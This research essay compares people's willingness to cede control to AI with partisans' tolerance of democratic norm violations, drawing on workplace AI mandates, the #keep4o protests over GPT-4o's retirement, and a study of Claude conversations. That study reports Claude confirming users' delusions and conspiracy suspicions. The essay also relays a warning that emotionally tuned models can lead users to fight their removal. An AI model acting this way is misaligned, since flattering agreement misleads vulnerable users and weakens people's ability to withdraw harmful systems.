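Many people who use AI at work haven't chosen to. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues examined 802 software developers whose output doubled under an employer's AI mandate. That gain is far larger than any convenience in the experiments on privacy or quizzes. It explains why an employer would require AI use, but it is much weaker evidence of how readily the developers would have given up control themselves.

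Suppose that using the system saves a developer effort worth 0.2 to her, and that the loss of control over her own work costs her 1. Left alone, she wouldn't use it. If refusing would damage her career by 3, she uses it, because

$$0.2 + 3 > 1$$

Two colleagues may use the same AI system every day, one because she has to and the other because he loves it and has no objections. An observer who sees only their daily use can't tell them apart. It would be a mistake to count both as having accepted a loss of control for convenience, since one of them had no choice.

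An employer that requires developers to use AI receives most of the benefit, but may also lose control. If ten developers each produce ten changes a week and the senior staff have fifty hours to review them, each change gets half an hour. If AI doubles the developers' output, each change gets fifteen minutes, unless the company hires more reviewers or uses AI to review. Review time can fall this way without anyone deciding that half as much checking is enough. The requirement may have been wise if the AI's work has fewer mistakes, but the number of changes doesn't measure how many mistakes they contain.

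Workers who are required to use AI can usually still choose how closely to read what it writes, so two developers on the same team can differ greatly in how much control they keep. If their deadlines leave them time to read, that difference would be better evidence of how much control people give up for convenience than the rate of adoption. A company that later lifted its requirement would provide a clearer test, since anyone who had used AI only because they had to could stop.

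### Why the figures can't be set beside lost votes

A control premium of 8% to 15% is not directly comparable to the 11.7 points of vote share that a candidate lost for norm-breaking in Graham and Svolik's experiment, though the figures look similar in size. The premium is a share of one person's expected earnings, while the lost vote share is the proportion of people who changed sides.

The share of voters who abandon a candidate for violating a democratic norm depends on how many were close to switching anyway. Suppose a violation lowers every voter's support for the candidate by 0.2, and let $b$ be how much a voter prefers that candidate on everything else. Only voters with $b$ between 0 and 0.2 switch. They make up 10% of the electorate if $b$ is spread evenly from −1 to 1, but only 2% if it is spread evenly from −5 to 5. A researcher who compared the two losses would conclude that the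 first electorate cared five times as much about democracy, even though voters in both care equally.

Other differences weaken the comparison further. Graham and Svolik's respondents gave up nothing real, while the quiz players lost money. A vote helps decide for everyone, but a person who switches on automatic approval decides mainly for herself. Ignoring a court, revealing a friend's email address and letting a partner answer a quiz question are also so unlike one another that a difference in what people would exchange for them may reflect only the things being exchanged, not the people.

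### An experiment that could compare them

A fair comparison would give the same people the same loss in both settings and measure it in the same units. For example, suppose a state board can overturn wrongful refusals of unemployment benefit. In the political version, a governor ignores the board's rulings. In the AI version, software makes the decisions and the board can no longer reverse them. Either way, an applicant who is wrongly refused can't get the refusal overturned.

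Respondents would choose between pairs of plans for running the state. Each plan would save the respondent a random amount in annual taxes, from nothing to, say, $1,000. Some plans would keep the board's power, and others would remove it, through either the governor or the software. In a third of the pairs, the plans would come from a Democrat and a Republican, in another third from candidates without parties, and in the rest they would be options in a referendum. The waiting time for a decision would also vary, so researchers could see what people would give up for speed as well as for money.

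For each version, they could then estimate

$$U = \gamma y - \delta M + \lambda P + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is the tax saving in dollars, $M$ is 1 if the board loses its power, $P$ is 1 if the plan comes from the respondent's own party, and $\varepsilon$ is the unpredictable part of her answers. The comparison should use $\delta/\gamma$, the tax saving that makes up for the board losing its power. If $\gamma$ is 0.01 and $\delta$ is 2, that saving is $200. If people answer the AI questions more carelessly, both estimates might halve, to 0.005 and 1. The ratio would still be $200, but the lost vote share could change.

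About 1,600 independent choices per group would usually be enough to detect a five-percentage-point difference between two groups in how often people choose a plan. Each respondent can make several choices, but one person's choices resemble one another, so 16 choices from each of 100 people provide less information than one choice from each of 1,600 people.

These choices are hypothetical, so a second part should use real ones. The researchers could hire people for four weeks of online work that software marks, and pay them a dollar for each task the software passes. Every worker starts with the right to have a person re-mark her work, and the researchers offer to buy that right at a random price, as Bursztyn and colleagues did with TikTok accounts. They also make the software wrongly fail 5 tasks in every 100, and after the study they repay any money workers lost to these errors. For a worker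 with 100 tasks, the right to a human re-mark is worth $5 if she catches every error.

A worker who understands this and asks for $6 is paying a control premium of 20%. A worker who sells for $2 either doesn't expect mistakes or would rather lose $3 than spend an evening on appeals, and the researchers can tell which by asking how many mistakes she expects. A second group would vote on whether everyone sells. In a third group, the employer would take the right away, and the researchers would record only how many workers still checked their marks.

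After two weeks, the researchers should let everyone who sold the right buy it back at the same price. By then, each worker will have had several good tasks marked as failures. If most buy it back, the early sales were mistakes that experience can correct. If most don't, the researchers should check whether the workers noticed the errors, because a worker who never looked at her marks can't have decided that the convenience was worth it.

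## Whether users defend convenience as partisans defend a party

People may give up a lot of control for convenience and still take it back once the software harms them. Partisans are harder to dissuade. Many stay with a politician who breaks democratic norms, and some don't admit that he has broken any. If AI users explain away harm as partisans do, incidents and warnings will change their behaviour much less than if they just like saving time.

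### Seeing one's own side as democratic

In Svolik's account, voters know that their candidate is breaking a norm and vote for him anyway. Krishnarajan (2022), in *Rationalizing Democracy*, tested whether people instead avoid choosing between policy and democracy by persuading themselves that conduct they like is democratic.

In October and November 2020, 3,331 Americans read short descriptions of things an unnamed senator had done or proposed. Krishnarajan randomly varied whether the policy was left-wing or right-wing, and whether the senator kept to democratic rules. For example, one description had the senator propose reducing immigration, and another added a ban on vocal pro-immigration activists protesting in public spaces. A matching pair had the senator propose increasing immigration, with and without a ban on the other side's activists. Respondents first said whether they approved,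 so that they could express their opinion of the policy separately. They then rated the effect on American democracy from 1 to 5.

Among left-wing respondents, 62% called a violation highly undemocratic when it served a right-wing policy, but only 36% did when it served a left-wing one. Among right-wing respondents, 51% did when it served a left-wing policy and 27% when it served a right-wing one. Nearly half of each side also thought that ordinary conduct by the other side made the country much less democratic.

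Respondents had already chosen the feature of democracy that mattered most to them, such as free elections or free speech. The bias remained when Krishnarajan asked about that feature, and even when the senator had violated it. It was larger for sweeping proposals, such as the ban on protests, than for minor breaches. This is in some tension with Hern and Jacob's finding that incumbents lose more often when their attacks on democracy are visible, although those losses could be due to opponents and undecided voters.

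Krishnarajan estimates that 66% of Americans saw an undemocratic act for a policy they liked as no less democratic than ordinary conduct for a policy they disliked. The estimate counts everyone whose political views fall in the ranges where respondents on average saw no difference, so it probably includes some people who did see one. He repeated the main parts of the experiment with more than 28,000 people in 22 democracies. In most of these countries, over half of those who read about a violation in support of a policy they favoured did not acknowledge that it was undemocratic. The share was highest in countries with recent democratic backsliding, including Hungary and Mexico. Citizens who excuse violations may make backsliding easier, or governments that commit violations may supply their supporters with excuses.

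Graham and Svolik's respondents recognised norm-breaking when they rated it in advance, but someone can call a practice undemocratic in general and see it differently when it brings her a policy she wants. In the formula used earlier, she accepts a violation when $b > \delta M$. Krishnarajan's results suggest that $M$ itself looks smaller to her as $b$ grows, so that she accepts it when

$$b > \delta(M - kb)$$

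Here $k$ is how much each unit of benefit shrinks the violation the voter perceives. The formula is an illustration and does not come from Krishnarajan. If $\delta = 2$ and $M = 1$, a voter with $b = 1.2$ who sees the violation as it is faces a penalty of 2 and leaves. If $k = 0.5$, she perceives a violation of only 0.4, so the penalty falls to 0.8 and she stays. A voter with $b = 2$ would see no violation and would stay however much she valued democracy.

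### Why partisans keep such beliefs

Krishnarajan varied policies rather than parties, and he could not tell whether people rationalised consciously. But a party gives its supporters extra reasons to hold on to a convenient judgement. A woman who thinks of herself as a Republican may take criticism of Republicans as criticism of her. If her family and friends are Republicans too, she risks an argument at dinner by admitting that their governor has rigged the courts. Hostility also gives her a reason to dismiss the Democrats who tell her about it. (Hostility may be the least important of these, since Broockman and colleagues reduced it without changing support for democratic norms.)

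The partisan voter also loses almost nothing by holding a false belief about the courts, because her one vote is very unlikely to decide the election, whereas a true belief could upset her.

Someone who wrongly believes that her tax software is accurate pays the penalty herself. She has good reason to find out the truth, and her friends are unlikely to mind if she does. That incentive disappears when the harm falls on a shared institution, because any one user, like any one voter, can then wrongly believe that all is well with almost no harm to herself.

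### Dropping a product and dropping AI

Convenience doesn't give users a party to belong to or an enemy to keep out. A traveller whose AI system books the wrong flight can try a competitor that evening without being accused of disloyalty. People often abandon a forecasting algorithm once they have seen it fail. Experienced users of Claude Code also interrupt it more often than beginners do, so they seem to be still looking for faults.

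However, people can easily recognise a forecasting mistake once they know the answer, whereas they may never find out that an AI system gave them poor advice about a career or a marriage.

Changing products also does little to restore human control. A voter who leaves her party can support a rival that promises to repair the courts. A manager who drops one company's software after a bad mistake will probably buy another's and let it make the same kinds of decisions. People could feel no loyalty to any AI product and still delegate more decisions to AI each year. Easy switching is therefore good evidence against brand loyalty, but much weaker evidence about whether people would take decisions back from AI altogether.

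### Habit, lost skills and livelihoods

Other things can keep people using AI after they have seen the harm. They forget how to do the work, they build a business around the software, or they turn to it without thinking. Let $s$ be the cost of going back to doing without AI. A user who judges the harm accurately then carries on as long as

$$b + s > \delta M$$

With the same numbers as before ($b = 1.2$, $\delta = 2$, $M = 1$), she stops if going back is no burden ($s = 0$), since 1.2 is less than 2. After some years of disuse, $s$ might reach 1. She then keeps using the software because 2.2 is more than 2, even though she can honestly say that it is harming her.

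Habit and party loyalty may look the same from outside, but they respond to different remedies. If the user's employer gave her time to relearn the work, lowering $s$ to 0.5, she would stop. The voter who talked herself out of seeing the violation never faced that difficulty, so making it easier to switch would not change her behavior.

People whose livelihoods depend on AI could come to defend it as partisans defend a party. A consultant who sells AI systems to hospitals has clients to reassure and colleagues who do the same work, and she may come to believe what she tells them. The pro-AI bloc that Jedlička imagines would consist largely of people like her. A nurse who uses the same system because the hospital requires it has no such reason to defend it.

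### The protests over GPT-4o

Some users form a group around an AI model and campaign for it. In early August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed an older one, GPT-4o, for most users. Within hours, thousands of people were protesting online, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% expressed dependence on it, mostly for work. Nearly half of the posts about dependence also expressed attachment, so the two are hard to separate. One person used the model as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow.

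The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are hardly typical users. They may also exaggerate for an audience.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that the protest was grief at losing a companion rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. Lai gives more weight to users who had spent months learning the model's quirks and building their work around them, and who had a practical complaint when it disappeared. Some posts express grief and others make practical complaints, but the figures for attachment and dependence suggest that grief was more common.

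Lai concludes that the forced removal turned private grievances into a protest about users' rights, though the data show only an association. Many people objected to having no choice, whatever they thought of GPT-5. This looks like the reactance that Jedlička describes, but here it made people defend an AI system against the company that ran it.

The protest returned when OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users discussed demonstrations at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and in other cities, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). The *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the campaigners a global coalition and accused OpenAI of a "calculated breach of trust". After the shutdown, TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* quoted people who mourned the model and described AI friends as "erased".

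So users of a product did form a group with a name, a cause and an opponent, in days rather than decades. But personal experience seems to have held the group together more than organisation did. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified more than 57,000 posts from the movement. About 11% discussed collective action and 10% discussed user rights and how companies should govern AI, while 30% discussed people's experiences with GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI.

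Most users did not join in. One reason OpenAI gave for retiring GPT-4o was that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, that could still be several hundred thousand people. The figure may also understate how many would have chosen the model, because OpenAI had restored it for paying customers and the percentage appears to cover everyone. Even so, the great majority moved to newer models with little protest, as people do when a convenience is replaced.

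The protesters wanted more say over which AI they used, so it would be unfair to say they were defending a loss of human control. But human control also includes being able to withdraw a system, and their campaign made that harder. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If a company found that such a model was dangerous, the people most exposed to the danger might fight to keep it. OpenAI gave way in August 2025 but not in February 2026, so users' attachment delayed the withdrawal by about six months but did not prevent it.

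The protests don't show whether these users would excuse harm as partisans do, because a person can miss GPT-4o and still accept evidence that it gave her bad advice.

### Harmful conversations that users liked

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about what happens once AI does harm. It examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. Its authors include several Anthropic employees and Duvenaud.

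They count a person as disempowered if her beliefs about reality are false, if her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or if she acts against her own values. This is narrower than a loss of human control over AI. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has a satellite system doesn't count as disempowered. A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, as when Claude confirms a delusion or writes every message in a romance.

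Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day at 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was concentrated in personal matters. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

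Claude models made these ratings. Over 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels. The rates are rough estimates.

Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average. Approval was also above average when a user had apparently come to believe something false, but well below average when users had made judgements or taken actions against their own values. Some, for example, had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it.

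People seem to treat AI as a convenience here, liking it until they notice the harm and then complaining, but the study's method partly produces this result. The researchers often identified these actions by looking for expressions of regret, so they could have missed a loyal user who sent the same message, lost her boyfriend and blamed him for it. The study also looked at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether the people who complained came back.

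The false beliefs look more like partisanship. Some users suspected that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them, and Claude told them they were right. They built further suspicions on each confirmation and seldom tested them. Among those who acted on such beliefs, most kept believing rather than expressing regret. But they were defending a story about their own lives, and Claude was useful because it agreed. If it stopped agreeing, they might drop it more quickly than a partisan would leave her party.

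This makes a safer product harder to sell. A user who wants agreement gives something up by moving to an AI system that questions her, even if both are free and equally fast. Companies that train their models on users' approval could therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models Anthropic uses to predict which answers people prefer, and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers.

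They also found that some of the heaviest users consulted Claude out of habit before almost everything they did. These users said they meant to act independently but kept coming back. People like this need help to stop depending on AI. They don't need to be told that they depend on it, because they already say so.

### Telling habit from loyalty

Researchers could easily adapt Krishnarajan's experiment. They could describe a serious mistake, such as a wrong dose of medicine, to regular users of either ChatGPT or Claude, and randomly vary which of the two made it. If users judged the mistake about equally serious either way, they would not be behaving like partisans. In Krishnarajan's study, the share of people who strongly condemned a violation was about 25 percentage points lower when it served their own side's policy. A gap close to that size would be alarming for products that people have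 used for only a few years.

That would test loyalty to a brand. Testing loyalty to AI in general would require telling some respondents that a human pharmacist made the same mistake. If heavy users of AI excused the software but condemned the pharmacist, while light users judged both alike, loyalty might be the reason. But heavy users might instead know more about how often each goes wrong, so the description should give the same error rate for both.

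Another test is to offer people a safer option that takes very little effort. Suppose a company adds a setting that makes its AI system ask before it spends money, which takes a user about ten seconds a day. The setting starts switched off for half the users and on for the other half, and everyone can change it. If 15% of the first group switch it on and 90% of the second group leave it on, most people have no strong view, and the company could restore a human check just by changing the default. If most of the second group switch it off, they mind even the ten seconds.

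The company should then tell half the users in each group, chosen at random, how much money the system had wrongly spent. People who only wanted to save time should become more willing to accept the check, since they now know what it is worth. If the news made no difference, the researchers would have to ask why, because some users may not have believed it and others may have decided they could afford the losses. A user who answers that the sum is too small to bother about is still trading money for convenience. One who insists that the customers must have given the system bad instructions, without having seen any of them, is reasoning much as Krishnarajan's respondents did.

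People who keep using the software because they have lost a skill need a different offer. After the software makes a serious mistake, an employer could give staff two paid weeks to relearn the work, with no penalty for being slow at first. If many accept and go back to making the decisions themselves, the difficulty of going back had kept them using the software.
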